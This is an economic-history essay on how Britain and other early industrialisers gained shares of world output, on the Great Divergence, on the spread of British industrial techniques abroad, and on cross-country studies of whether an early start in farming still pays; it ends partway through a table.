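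A country's share of world output equals its share of world population multiplied by its output per person relative to the world average. In 1870 Britain had 2.5 percent of the world's people and 3.6 times the average output per person, so it produced 9 percent of world output. The same calculation on Maddison's figures for earlier years splits Britain's rise into a population factor and an output-per-person factor, which multiply to give the total rise, apart from rounding.

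| Starting year | Share of world GDP in that year | Growth of the share by 1870 | Part from population | Part from output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1.1 percent | 7.9 times | 2.7 times | 2.9 times |
| 1600 | 1.8 percent | 5.0 times | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 1700 | 2.9 percent | 3.1 times | 1.7 times | 1.8 times |
| 1820 | 5.2 percent | 1.7 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |

Population growth contributed nearly as much as productivity growth to the rise in Britain's share of world output, regardless of the starting year. Britain's population almost quadrupled between 1700 and 1870, while the world's roughly doubled.

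The starting year matters far more. Britain's share grew almost eightfold from 1500, but it had already multiplied by 2.5 before 1700, when there were no factories and most Britons still worked the land. An estimate of industry's effect should start in the eighteenth century, which makes the gain about threefold or less. Some writers use the eightfold figure to project how far the American share might rise after AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI able to do essentially all the mental work that people do).

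The eightfold figure is probably too high. Maddison estimated British income in 1500 at 714 dollars per person, but newer estimates in Bolt and van Zanden's 2013 update are about 900 dollars for England as early as 1300. Replacing only the 1500 figure with 900 dollars would reduce the eightfold rise to about sixfold.

### The wider group of early industrialisers

Britain's share fell while the share of the countries that industrialized after it was still growing. Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together produced 25 percent of world output in 1820, 43 percent in 1870, 54 percent in 1913 and 57 percent in 1950. In 2001 they had 12 percent of the world's people and still produced 45 percent of its output.

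The United States accounted for most of the increase, largely because of its growing population. The American share of world GDP rose fifteenfold between 1820 and 1950. The country's share of world population rose more than sixfold, while its output per person rose only 2.4 times relative to the world average. The first farmers also gained mainly by filling land with more people. War damage elsewhere contributed to the American peak of 27 percent in 1950. German output, for example, was only 12 percent higher in 1950 than in 1913.

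The European followers gained mostly in productivity. Bairoch estimated industrial output per person on a scale where Britain in 1900 equals 100. Macmillan reprints the figures for ten countries, all of which were between 4 and 10 in 1750. By 1913 the United States had reached 126, Britain 115, Belgium 88 and Germany 85. China had dropped from 8 to 3, and India, by then under colonial rule, from 7 to 2. Industry therefore spread quickly among a fairly small number of countries, which moved far ahead of the largest Asian economies.

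Bairoch also estimated total output for a broader group of developed countries, which adds Japan, Russia and the rest of Europe. He and Maddison both put this group's share of world output at a little over 70 percent in 1950. They disagree about its earlier share, which Bairoch puts at 31 percent in 1830 and Maddison at 37 percent in 1820. Estimates of how much the early industrialisers gained therefore depend partly on how rich Asia is thought to have been before they industrialised.

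### When the Great Divergence began

The Great Divergence is historians' name for the widening income gap between the industrialising countries, mostly Western, and everyone else. Kenneth Pomeranz (2000), who made the term famous, argued that it started late. In his view, the richest parts of China, Japan and Western Europe were similar around 1750, and all were running short of land and energy. Western Europe escaped these limits only in the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, partly by importing food and raw materials grown on distant land.

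Maddison found Pomeranz's argument unconvincing. By his estimates, Western Europe's income per person caught up with China's in the fourteenth century and was twice as high by 1820. In 1800 nearly 11 percent of Western Europeans lived in towns of more than 10,000 people, compared with under 4 percent of Chinese. He also objected that Pomeranz had compared Chinese life expectancy at age one with English life expectancy at birth. This made English lives look shorter than they were, because 17 percent of infants in eighteenth-century England died before their first birthday.

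Comparing whole countries is a little unfair to Pomeranz, whose more careful claim was only about the leading regions. The lower Yangtze, the country's richest region, had about 18 percent of China's people. Using tax revenue as a rough guide, Maddison put income there at about 870 dollars per person in 1750, compared with 1,080 in Western Europe and more than 1,400 in Britain. A later study, which Bolt and van Zanden describe in their 2013 update, compared one district of the Yangtze delta with the Netherlands in the 1820s and found a real income gap of 40 to 50 percent.

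Stephen Broadberry, Hanhui Guan and David Daokui Li (2018) reconstructed Chinese output over almost nine centuries and concluded that the divergence began before the industrial revolution. According to Bolt and van Zanden, these estimates and those of a second, independent team both show Chinese output per person falling by about a third during the eighteenth century. So the gap opened partly because China became poorer. If Chinese income per person fell by a third to reach Maddison's 600 dollars in 1820, it was about 900 dollars in 1700, and China's share of world output in 1700 was about 30 percent rather than the 22 percent in the table.

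The evidence favours an early start to the divergence, which weakens any claim that industry created Europe's lead. But most of the gap appeared later. In Bolt and van Zanden's revised series, Western European income per person was 2.1 times East Asia's in 1820 and 6.5 times in 1950. GGDC's *The Maddison Project* (2024) reports that the newest version of the database dates the acceleration of the world economy to after 1820, although there were pockets of growth before then.

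### Rich and poor countries since 1870

The economist Lant Pritchett estimated the worldwide income gap between rich and poor countries in *Divergence, Big Time* (1997). He had no income data for most poor countries in 1870, so he assumed that their income per person was at least enough to survive on. Marginal Revolution's *Convergence, Big Time* (2018) quotes his finding that the ratio of the richest country's income per person to the poorest's grew roughly fivefold between 1870 and 1990. *GDP per capita since 1820* (Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden, 2014) found that the richest countries were about five times as rich as the poorest in 1820 and more than thirty times as rich in 1950.

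Income gaps widened even while factories were spreading. The economist Agustín Bénétrix and co-authors found that between 1920 and 1990 manufacturing output per person tended to grow faster in less industrialised countries, especially from 1950 to 1973. But manufacturing is only one part of an economy, so countries can build factories for decades without closing the gap in total income.

Incomes converge unconditionally if poor countries grow faster on average than rich ones, without adjusting for differences in schooling, government or anything else. *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Patel, Subramanian and Sandefur, 2021) found that this had been happening since the mid-1990s, mainly because poor countries had started growing faster. Fewer of them were suffering economic disasters. According to the Center for Global Development's *CGD in the News*, average growth was negative in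 42 percent of low-income countries in the 1980s but in only 16 percent in the 2000s and 2010s. Incomes converged at 0.7 percent a year from 2005 to 2015, a rate that would halve the gap in about a century.

Kremer, whose work on population and technology also bears on the growth-mode debate, studied the same change with Jack Willis and Yang You in *Converging to Convergence*. They regressed countries' growth on the logarithm of their income, so a negative slope means convergence. According to Mendez (2026), in *Converging to Convergence*, a walk-through of their paper, the slope was positive in the 1960s, stayed near zero from the 1970s to the 1990s, and turned clearly negative around 2000. To explain the change, they used an identity from statistics:

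unconditional slope = conditional slope + δλ

The conditional slope compares countries that are alike in some other respect, such as how democratic they are. The term δ measures how strongly that characteristic is associated with income, and λ measures how strongly it is associated with growth among countries with the same income. Richer countries still had more democratic governments and other supposedly favourable institutions, so δ hardly changed after 1990. But λ shrank for many of these characteristics, meaning that countries without them no longer grew so much more slowly. The identity does not show why λ shrank.

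Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian (2026) withdrew their earlier conclusion in *We Were Wrong About Convergence*. They now find that poor countries are falling behind again, according to Hoffman's summary in *Is GDP a Kind of Factory?*. Hoffman also cites the writer David Oks, who attributes the whole episode of catch-up and reversal to China's industrial boom. In Oks's account, the boom raised incomes in countries that exported copper, soybeans, iron and oil until Chinese demand slowed in the mid-2010s. If he is right, many of these countries benefited from high export prices for a time without ever fully entering the industrial growth mode.

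Studies of convergence usually count every country equally, so Mali has as much influence on the result as China. Shares of world output depend on each country's total output, so China's growth can reduce the early industrialisers' share even while most poor countries fall behind. In Bolt and van Zanden's OECD series, Western European income per person was 2.5 times East Asian income in 2016, not far above the ratio of 2.1 in 1820. Over the same period, it rose from about three times sub-Saharan African income to eleven times. Basis Point Insight's *Global Economic Convergence Is Stalling* puts Chinese income per person at 33.5 percent of the American level in 2026, up from 29.2 percent in 2021. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so its total output is now roughly a third larger at purchasing power parity, although it remains well behind at market exchange rates.

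On these figures, the early industrialisers as a group kept their lead for much longer than any single country did. Britain lost first place in manufacturing within two decades of its peak, and the American share of world GDP has fallen since 1950. Counting Japan, the first Asian country to industrialise, the group's share of world GDP was 45 percent in 1870, 60 percent in 1950, 52 percent in 2001 and 44 percent in 2008. In all four years it was more than twice the group's share of the world's population.

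## Historical records: how industrial techniques left Britain

Britain lost first place in manufacturing to countries whose first modern mills had used British designs and often British mechanics. For most of the industrial revolution, helping designs or mechanics leave Britain was a crime. Britain was a first mover that tried to keep its techniques from spreading. The surviving records give a fair idea of why it failed and why many countries still gained little from copying those techniques.

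### The bans and how people evaded them

Parliament first tried to keep skilled workers in the country. Under an act of 1719, anyone who recruited them for foreign employers faced a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison. A craftsman already abroad who ignored an official warning to come home within six months lost the right to inherit or own land in Britain. In 1750 Parliament raised the penalty to £500 and a year in prison for each worker recruited.

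The main bans on exporting machinery came later. Jeremy (1977) traced them in *Damming the Flood* using the papers of the Board of Trade, which did much to coordinate enforcement. Acts of 1774, 1781 and 1782 covered textile equipment. Two more, in 1785 and 1786, covered the metal trades and equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather goods. In 1799 Parliament also made it an offence to entice coal miners abroad.

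Britain had too few officials to enforce these laws. Port officers could ask emigrants to swear that they were not skilled workers, but an oath stopped only people who were unwilling to lie. Jeremy quotes an 1817 letter from Samuel Mearbeck, who had reached Boston with a set of cutlery tools. When American customs officers asked him about the oath, he quoted a satirical poem which said that whoever imposes an oath is the one who makes it. Machines were harder to hide than skills, but smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could even insure it, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog digest of Jeremy's article.

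Foreign governments also paid people to break the law. John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester, had joined the Jacobite rebellion of 1745, escaped from prison and settled in France. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes how he worked for the French Bureau of Commerce for decades, collecting tools and samples and enticing experienced English workers to France. John Harris's *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer* found that France went on acquiring British workers, machines and methods despite the act of 1719.

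The bans also became contradictory. Parliament let skilled workers emigrate from 1824 but kept the ban on exporting many machines until 1843, so for nearly twenty years a mechanic could legally go to France and build a machine there that was illegal to export. From 1825 the Board of Trade could license exports case by case, and it often approved machine tools that foreigners could use to make the banned machines. Cotton manufacturers mostly wanted to keep the ban because it handicapped their foreign rivals. Machine makers wanted foreign customers, and Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* adds that many industrialists thought the ban only encouraged other countries to develop their own machinery.

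*Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* (Clark 1987) quotes an estimate that about 2,000 British artisans had moved to the Continent by 1825. It also dates the first modern spinning mills to 1771 in Britain, 1778 in France, 1791 in the United States, 1793 in Russia and 1799 in Belgium. A British firm shipped a steam-powered mill to Calcutta in 1817. At Hanson's industrial doubling time of 15 years, France was half a doubling behind Britain, Belgium two and India three. The bans may have lengthened these delays, but they did not give Britain a monopoly.

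### Samuel Slater in Rhode Island

Slater grew up in Derbyshire and at about fourteen became an apprentice to Jedediah Strutt, a business partner of Richard Arkwright. Arkwright's water frame, driven by a water wheel, drew out cotton between rollers and spun it continuously. In more than six years at Strutt's mill, Slater learned how the machines worked and how to manage the people who ran them.

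In 1789 Slater sailed for New York, by most accounts posing as a farm worker. He carried no drawings or models, so a search would have found only his apprenticeship papers. The Rhode Island merchant Moses Brown already owned American copies of Arkwright's machines, but nobody could make them spin usable yarn at a profit. Slater wrote to Brown offering to help, inspected the machines and judged them nearly worthless. In April 1790 they agreed that Slater would build new ones in return for half the profits.

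Slater then needed local help to reconstruct the machinery from memory. Sylvanus Brown did the woodwork, and the Wilkinson family, ironworkers in Pawtucket, forged the metal parts. The carding machine, which combs raw cotton into loose strands, caused months of trouble. In December 1790 the mill began spinning with 72 spindles, worked by a handful of children. In 1793 the partners moved into a building designed as a mill. Over the following years, people who had trained there left to start their own mills.

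American mills were working about 31,000 spindles in 1809, when Britain had more than four million, so the spread of the technique had hardly changed the balance of output. American spinners expanded much faster once an embargo and then the War of 1812 kept British goods out. Jeremy's *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* describes a similar pattern in Philadelphia, where market forces and technical constraints helped determine which British machines entrepreneurs adopted, and when.

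### The Cockerills in Belgium

William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, sought work in Russia and Sweden before settling in 1799 in Verviers, a wool town then in France and now in Belgium. The cloth manufacturers Simonis and Biolley hired Cockerill to build carding and spinning machines for wool. They wanted to keep the machines from their competitors, but Cockerill's son-in-law, James Hodson, was soon building them for other firms. In 1807 Cockerill opened a workshop in Liège and sold machines to anyone who could pay.

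Cockerill's sons moved into heavy industry. In 1817 John and James Cockerill acquired a former bishop's palace at Seraing, near Liège, from the king of the Netherlands, who then ruled Belgium. They made steam engines there, added a coke-fired blast furnace, and bought coal mines to supply it. The king put state money into the business. In 1835 the works built Belgium's first locomotive, and by the end of the decade it employed more than 2,000 people. The firm ran out of cash in 1839, but the works survived.

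Slater had brought over one kind of mill, but the Cockerills brought the ability to make machines, so manufacturers elsewhere on the Continent no longer needed a smuggler or a British emigrant. Britain's export ban then partly helped the Cockerills by keeping their most capable competitors out of the market.

### When copying did not pay

Most early adopters of British techniques lived in places with coal, ironworkers and rich customers. A machine that made money in Britain might lose money elsewhere. Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, calculates this for the spinning jenny, a hand-powered frame from the 1760s that let one person spin many threads at once. Holker's son brought one to France in 1771, and the government promoted it. Yet France had only about 900 jennies in 1790, while Britain had about 20,000.

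Allen asked what return a woman spinning at home would earn on a jenny with 24 spindles:

J = Σ (w·ΔL − m) / (1 + r)ᵗ, summed over ten years

Here J is the price of the jenny, w is a day's wage, ΔL is the number of working days it saves each year, m is the yearly cost of repairs, and r is the rate of return. In Allen's central case, a woman spins for the equivalent of 100 full days a year and the jenny triples her hourly output, so it saves about 67 days. An English jenny cost about 134 days' wages and earned 38 percent a year. In France it cost 311 days' wages and earned 2.5 percent, while in India it would have lost money. Other investments paid about 15 percent, so by this calculation the French were sensible to ignore the jenny.

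Allen's result depends on the odd assumption that his spinner makes no more yarn than before, so the machine works for 33 days a year and then stands idle. Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011) point this out in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution* and calculate that if she works the same hours as before and sells three times as much yarn, the return rises to 139 percent in England and 54 percent in France. They conclude that France's reluctance remains a mystery. They assume that yarn keeps selling for what it cost to spin by hand, which became less realistic as machines made yarn cheaper. But they are right that wages alone do not explain why the French were slow to adopt the machine.

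Allen has a stronger case on fuel. In an essay for VoxEU, he describes an ironworks that the French government sponsored in Burgundy in the 1780s, with four coke furnaces, plenty of capital and experienced English engineers. It failed commercially because coal cost too much. British engineers later weakened Britain's advantage by making their machines more economical. Steam engines burned 45 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour in the early eighteenth century and two by the middle of the nineteenth, and by then they were profitable even where coal was expensive.

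The need for skilled workers was a further obstacle. Harris, in *Essays in Industry and Technology in the Eighteenth Century*, treats coal-based techniques as the foundation of British leadership and the skills of ordinary workmen as important to the spread of those techniques. A furnace worker knew from long practice what a good melt looked like, and nobody had written that down. French cotton firms had to learn how to run a factory. Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2020), in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, found that early French mills varied widely in productivity because owners were still working out matters such as where to put the machines. Average productivity then rose largely because the least productive mills closed.

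### The same machines with different workers

More than a century after Arkwright, mills around the world could buy nearly identical British equipment and hire British mechanics to install it. Most countries also had much cheaper labour than Britain. But Clark found that in 1911 Britain still had 40 percent of the world's factory cotton spindles and 81 percent of net exports of cotton yarn and cloth.

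Clark's explanation starts with how many machines each worker tended. The table gives figures for about 1910, with machines converted into loom equivalents. The last two columns show the cost of turning cotton into cloth relative to England, where it is set at 1. The first assumes that workers everywhere tended as many machines as English workers did, and the second uses the actual numbers.

| Country or region | Weekly wage, dollars | Looms or equivalent per worker | Cost at English staffing | Cost at actual staffing |
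|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England | 8.80 | 2.97 | 1.59 | 1.25 |
| England | 5.00 | 2.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Germany | 3.80 | 1.28 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| France | 3.70 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 1.33 |
| Japan | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| India | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| China | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

Chinese wages were about a ninth of English ones, but a Chinese mill needed more than four times as many workers per machine. Low wages would justify the extra workers only if those workers saved something else, for example by getting more cloth out of each machine, and Clark found no sign that they did in 1910. In the 1920s Chinese and Japanese spindles produced about 15 percent more per hour than British ones, but Clark calculated that even a gain of that size would have justified only about a seventh of the extra workers.

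After ruling out differences in machinery, materials and training, Clark attributed the gap to local culture. This is mostly an argument by elimination. In an experiment by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2013), management advice raised productivity in Indian textile plants by 17 percent within a year. That is far too little to close a fourfold gap, but it suggests that some of what looks like inefficient labour is inefficient management. Japan is harder for Clark to explain, because its workers tended about as few machines as India's in 1910, yet it overtook Britain as an exporter of cotton cloth in 1933.

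Whatever the cause, countries that adopted the machines achieved only part of Britain's productivity, which explains how factories could spread to a dozen countries while Britain kept most of the export trade.

### French cotton spinning under the blockade

If followers need practice to become productive, competition from the leader may stop them from ever getting it. Cheap British yarn could bankrupt a French spinner who was still learning. In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, Juhász (2015) tested this using the Napoleonic Wars, when France tried to shut British goods out of Europe.

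The blockade was enforced unevenly. French troops enforced it fairly well along the northern coast, but the British navy controlled the Mediterranean and, from 1808, a Spanish revolt opened the Iberian peninsula to British trade. Goods that had crossed the Channel now went through Gibraltar and Malta, or through the North Sea island of Heligoland and the Swedish port of Gothenburg. Juhász reconstructed the routes from shipping news in Lloyd's List. For the average French department, the effective distance to London, measured in kilometres of overland travel, rose from 379 to 1,055. It rose much more in the north than in the south, for reasons that had little to do with cotton.

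Juhász then compared 88 departments of the French Empire in 1803 and 1812:

(spindles per thousand people) = αᵢ + δₜ + γ·ln(distance to London)

The term αᵢ accounts for permanent differences between departments, and δₜ accounts for changes common to all of them between the two years. The estimate of γ was about 33, so doubling the effective distance was associated with roughly 23 more spindles per thousand people. Predicted capacity was higher in a department with a fairly large shock than in one with a fairly small shock, by about as much as the average department had in 1812. Across the empire, the number of spindles rose from 380,000 to about 1.4 million, even though the war made raw cotton more expensive.

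Two findings suggest that the blockade, rather than industrialization already under way, explains the growth of cotton spinning in northern France. Juhász found no similar pattern in wool spinning or leather, which had little trade with Britain and no new machines. After accounting for access to large towns, there was also no clear evidence that cotton spinning had been growing faster in the favoured departments before the war. The effect lasted after peace returned. Each extra spindle that a department had in 1812 because of the blockade was associated with about three extra in 1840 and five or six in 1887.

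Juhász reports in the published version of *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2018) that the protected regions had higher industrial output per person until the second half of the nineteenth century "but not later". Because France kept barriers against British cotton after 1815, comparing French regions cannot show that the mills would have survived free trade, but a rise in French cotton exports suggests that some became competitive. Juhász told the American Economic Association (2017) that the argument for protecting young industries only really works for countries behind the technological frontier.

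### Technical books in Japanese

Slater and the Cockerills carried knowledge in their heads, which worked best between countries with similar cultures. Japan was far from Britain and few of its people read English, yet it became the first non-Western country to industrialize, and did so abruptly. In 1883, fifteen years after the Meiji Restoration brought a reforming government to power, about 80 percent of Japan's exports were still raw or barely processed goods. By 1896 the manufactured share had tripled to about 60 percent.

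Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) argue in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* that Japanese entrepreneurs suddenly became able to read about how modern industry worked. The three researchers searched library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages. In 1870, 84 percent of those books were in English, French, German or Italian, and only 71 books were in Arabic. Japanese also had very few, but by 1890 it had more than any language except English and French.

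Japanese had no words for much of the new machinery, so translators struggled until the government sponsored technical dictionaries. The government then paid for translations on a large scale, and its employees made up 74 percent of the translators.

To test whether the books mattered, Juhász and colleagues measured how much each industry stood to gain from British technology by comparing the wording of its English-language technical manuals with that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Textile manuals overlapped heavily with the patents, and charcoal manuals hardly at all. In Japan, if an industry scored one standard deviation higher on this measure, its exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster between 1880 and 1910, and its productivity grew 1.2 points a year faster. This pattern appeared only after the translations. It was weaker in countries that used one of the four main technical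 languages. Poorer regions without the books showed no such pattern on average, and in some it was reversed.

This is good evidence that industries able to use British knowledge grew faster in Japan once the books existed. It is weaker evidence that the books caused this growth, because Japan was also building railways, banks and engineering schools in the same decades, and the industries closest to British patents may have gained most from those too. Juhász and colleagues call written knowledge necessary but not sufficient. Their result fits Hanson's tentative idea that industry grew fast because specialists began to write things down, but the writing had to be in a language people could read.

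### Conquest, tariffs and Indian textiles

Japan had a government that wanted its people to industrialize. Western treaties held its import duties to about 5 percent for decades, but it could still raise taxes, translate foreign texts and train people. Peoples under European rule could not make these choices. In 1750, for example, Parliament banned new steel furnaces in the American colonies, and Slater's mill opened only after the United States became independent.

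India is the most important case because its cotton industry was so large. Allen estimates that Bengal alone produced about 85 million pounds of cotton cloth a year in the mid-eighteenth century, when Britain imported about three million pounds of raw cotton. To protect its own weavers and printers, Britain banned most printed Indian cottons in 1701 and forbade people to wear or use them in 1721, long before Lancashire had machines that could compete.

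After the East India Company conquered Bengal in 1757, it forced weavers to deliver cloth at low prices and barred them from selling to other merchants. In the early nineteenth century, Indian cottons faced duties in Britain that the historian H. H. Wilson, writing in the 1840s, put at 70 to 80 percent, while British cottons entered India almost freely. Under pressure from Lancashire, the colonial government abolished India's cotton duties in 1882. When it restored them for revenue in the 1890s, it put a matching tax on cloth from Indian mills so that the duties would not protect them.

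Indian nationalists such as Romesh Chunder Dutt largely blamed these policies for ruining India's textile industry. Many economic historians give more weight to machines. Stephen Broadberry and Bishnupriya Gupta (2009) argue that British wages, more than four times India's in the early eighteenth century, encouraged British firms to mechanize, and that Britain was already gaining the competitive advantage by the end of the century. David Clingingsmith and Jeffrey Williamson (2008) date the start of the decline earlier. In their account, the breakup of the Mughal Empire damaged farming, which raised grain prices and therefore the wages weavers needed, and cheap factory cloth became the main cause of the decline from about 1810.

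The timing supports them on exports. Indian cloth lost ground both in Britain and in markets it did not control, and fairer tariffs could not have stopped machine-made yarn from becoming far cheaper. But this does not settle whether India would have built its own factories sooner if it had governed itself. The French evidence suggests that a period of protection can start an industry, and India never had one under British rule. Mexico, independent from 1821, protected its cotton industry and had more than 100,000 mechanical spindles by 1843. By Clark's figures, though, Mexican mills still cost 19 percent more to run than English ones in 1910.

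Egypt's ruler, Muhammad Ali, built state cotton mills from the 1810s onward, with European machines and technicians. An Anglo-Ottoman treaty of 1838 banned state monopolies and capped import duties. In 1840 and 1841 the European powers forced Egypt to accept the treaty and to shrink its army, an important customer for the mills. Most of the mills soon closed. Historians dispute how much the powers were to blame, since the mills already suffered from broken machinery, expensive fuel and conscripted workers.

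Indian merchants still built mills in Bombay under colonial rule, starting in the 1850s, and Clark reports that the industry grew by 5.1 percent a year in the two decades before 1910. British policy probably explains little of India's loss of export markets and more of its slow recovery, but nobody can reliably measure either effect. In *Industrial Policy and the Great Divergence*, Juhász and Steinwender describe research measuring the effects of nineteenth-century industrial policy as thin, though growing.

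### Ding on invention and adoption

Most of these cases concern countries that wanted to catch up. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks which country becomes the most powerful, and argues that adopting technology widely matters more than inventing it first. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* challenges an older theory that countries rise by dominating a few new industries, according to a review by Wellisz (2024), *Tomorrow's Electricity*. Ding says long-run growth comes from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that are useful in many sectors and take decades to spread through them.

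The Elliott School's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* describes the evidence as case studies of past industrial revolutions backed by statistical analysis. Germany led in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the late nineteenth century, but Ding credits the American rise to the spread of machine-made interchangeable parts across many industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the third case, as the Foundation for American Innovation summarizes it, Japan led in semiconductors and consumer electronics in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, which had more software engineers and used computers across its whole economy. Ding expects AI to follow the same pattern and thinks the United States is better placed than China to train the people it will need.

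It is hard to separate the effect of adopting technology from the effect of population size in Ding's theory. Population growth accounted for most of the rise in the American share of world output. Japan had about half as many people as the United States in 1990, so it would have needed twice the American output per person to match total American output. Neither the American rise nor Japan's failure to catch up requires a theory of technology to explain it. Ding can answer that size alone is not enough, since China and India had far more people than Britain in 1870 and much less industrial power. But three revolutions with a handful of contenders are too few to show how much of a great power's rise came from adopting technology well and how much from having a large population to adopt it.

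## Cross-country statistics: whether an early start still pays

Historians have only a few contests between great powers to study, while economists can compare well over a hundred countries. People took up farming thousands of years earlier in some of these countries than in others, and several studies have used these differences to test whether an early start still goes with a high income. Most measure income per person, which is a serious limitation here because a head start that produced more people rather than richer people would hardly show up.

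### What a thousand years of farming is worth

The basic method is to find the line that best fits an equation of this kind:

ln(income per person today) = a + b·(years since farming began) + c·(other characteristics)

Because income enters as a logarithm, b measures a proportional difference in income rather than a difference in dollars. If b is positive, countries where farming began earlier are richer on average. The other characteristics, such as climate or access to the sea, are known as controls. With them included, b reflects differences between countries that are alike in those respects. The equation cannot show whether early farming made a country rich or some third factor explains both.

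Ola Olsson and Christopher Paik fitted the simplest version, without controls, to 158 countries in *Western Reversal Since the Neolithic* (2020). They estimated b at 0.000147, so each extra thousand years of farming went with about 16 percent more income per person in 2005. By this estimate, a country where farming began 10,000 years ago would be about twice as rich as one where it began 5,000 years ago.

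A 16 percent difference in income is small, since an economy growing at 2 percent a year gains that much in a little over seven years. A thousand-year lead in farming therefore corresponds to a lead of about seven years in modern income, so nearly all of the early lead has disappeared.

### Wild grasses and large mammals

The date of the first farms is risky to use in such an equation because archaeologists often revise it, and because the qualities that made a society take up farming early might also have made it rich later. *Biogeography and Long-Run Economic Development* (Olsson and Hibbs, 2002) therefore uses conditions that people could not have created. It counts the species of heavy-seeded wild grass and of domesticable mammals over 45 kilograms that lived in each part of the world in prehistory. The idea comes from Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), which argues that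 Eurasia had the best plants and animals for farming and that its long east-west axis helped crops to spread.

The sample covers 112 countries. It excludes countries that depend mainly on oil, and also the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, where European settlers brought their own crops and techniques. The plant and animal counts alone accounted for almost 40 percent of the variation in the logarithm of income per person in 1997. When climate and the shape of the continent were included, predicted income rose from about 1,000 dollars under the worst conditions to about 8,600 under the best. Actual incomes in the sample ranged from 369 dollars in Ethiopia to 21,974 in Luxembourg.

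Climate still affects harvests and disease, so some of that predicted gap doesn't come from an early start. Government matters too. Among countries with equally good government, one that was a standard deviation better endowed with plants and animals was about 32 percent richer.

The growth model that Olsson and Hibbs built to explain these results fits history badly. It assumes that the farming era lasts equally long everywhere and that no society learns from another. Farming reached Britain about 4,500 years after it began in the Near East, so the model, taken literally, implies that Britain industrialized 4,500 years after Iraq. Olsson and Hibbs reasonably describe their equations as stylized aids to thinking, but the equations leave out copying between societies, which is the most likely reason such a long head start now makes so little difference.

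The statistics also rest on less evidence than the sample of 112 countries suggests, because all the countries in a region share the same plant and animal counts, leaving only seven different values. *Another, Simpler Look* objects that the test relies on one set of observations, and argues that the ranking of the world's regions has held steady only for limited periods.

Putterman (2006), in *Agriculture, diffusion, and development*, gave each country its own date for the start of farming. Countries that started earlier still tended to have higher incomes in 1997, though the correlation was slightly weaker than in the coarser data. The fit improved significantly when he corrected for migration since 1500, which raises the question of whether an early start benefits a place or the people who come from it.

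### Peoples and places

In *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?*, Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010) scored the territories of more than a hundred modern countries on the technologies in use there in 1000 BC, in the year 0 and in 1500, before European colonization. The list for 1500 has 24 items, including steel, paper, firearms and the magnetic compass, as well as the main way of getting food. Scores run from 0 to 1, with equal weight for farming, transport, communications, industry and war.

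A territory's technology score in 1500 explained 18 percent of the variation in the logarithm of income per person in 2002, and a country with the top score was about five times as rich as one with the bottom score. The obvious exceptions were the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They were among the least technically advanced places in 1500 and are among the richest now, because Europeans largely replaced the original inhabitants.

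Louis Putterman and David Weil (2010) estimated where the ancestors of the present population of each of 165 countries were living in 1500. They then replaced the history of each country's land with the average history of its people's ancestral homelands. This made early farming and early states much better predictors of income today.

When Comin and colleagues did the same with technology, the share of variation explained rose from 18 to 50 percent. The coefficient of 3.26 means that a population whose ancestors had every technique on the list would be 26 times as rich as one whose ancestors had none. Actual averages are less extreme, with Western Europeans scoring 0.92 and sub-Saharan Africans 0.30. These scores predict a 7.6-fold gap in income, while the actual gap is 13.3-fold. Controlling for latitude, tropical climate and lack of a coast reduces the 26-fold difference to between 6-fold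 and 13-fold. With these controls, the scores for 1000 BC and the year 0 do not reliably predict present income.

The result for 1500 may reflect an early lead that built on itself, since existing techniques make new ones easier to adopt. Medieval clockmakers, for instance, developed skills later used in the precision machining of factory equipment. To test this idea, Comin and colleagues compared sectors within the same country, which removes the influence of anything that affects the whole country at once, such as its laws. A country that was relatively advanced in one sector tended to stay relatively advanced in it. But they do not claim that technology in 1500 caused present incomes. The technologies they counted include heavy naval guns and ships able to cross the Atlantic, and some of the persistence may exist because high-scoring peoples went on to conquer and enslave many of the low-scoring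 ones.

Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson found the opposite pattern in *Reversal of Fortune* (2002), which looks only at former European colonies. They used the share of people living in towns in 1500 as a sign of prosperity. Among 41 former colonies, a share 10 percentage points higher was associated with about half the income per person in 1995. The lands of the Mughal, Aztec and Inca empires are now much poorer than North America and Australia, which were thinly populated. Acemoglu and his co-authors argue that colonial institutions caused this reversal. Europeans set up governments to extract wealth where there were many people to tax and put to work, but settled in large numbers where there were few. In those settlements they gave themselves secure property rights, which became far more valuable once industry arrived.

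Areendam Chanda, Justin Cook and Louis Putterman (2014) reran this test using ancestry. They still found a reversal among territories, as rich regions of the colonial world lost their place, but the descendants of people from technically advanced regions tended to stay ahead wherever they lived, and these lineages gained a great deal of land. Ancestry cannot show what the migrants brought with them, which could have been institutions, education, trading contacts or simply the power to take the best land.

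### How the oldest farming regions fell behind their neighbours

Colonization does not explain why the Near East lost its lead, because that happened earlier. The table gives average technology scores from Comin and colleagues. The last column shows how intensively countries used ten modern technologies, such as electricity, tractors and mobile phones, at various dates between 1970 and 2002, with the United States set at 1. The lists of techniques changed over time, so comparing regions within a column is safer than following one region across a row.

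| Region | 1000 BC | Year 0 | 1500 | 1970–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East and North Africa | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| China | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
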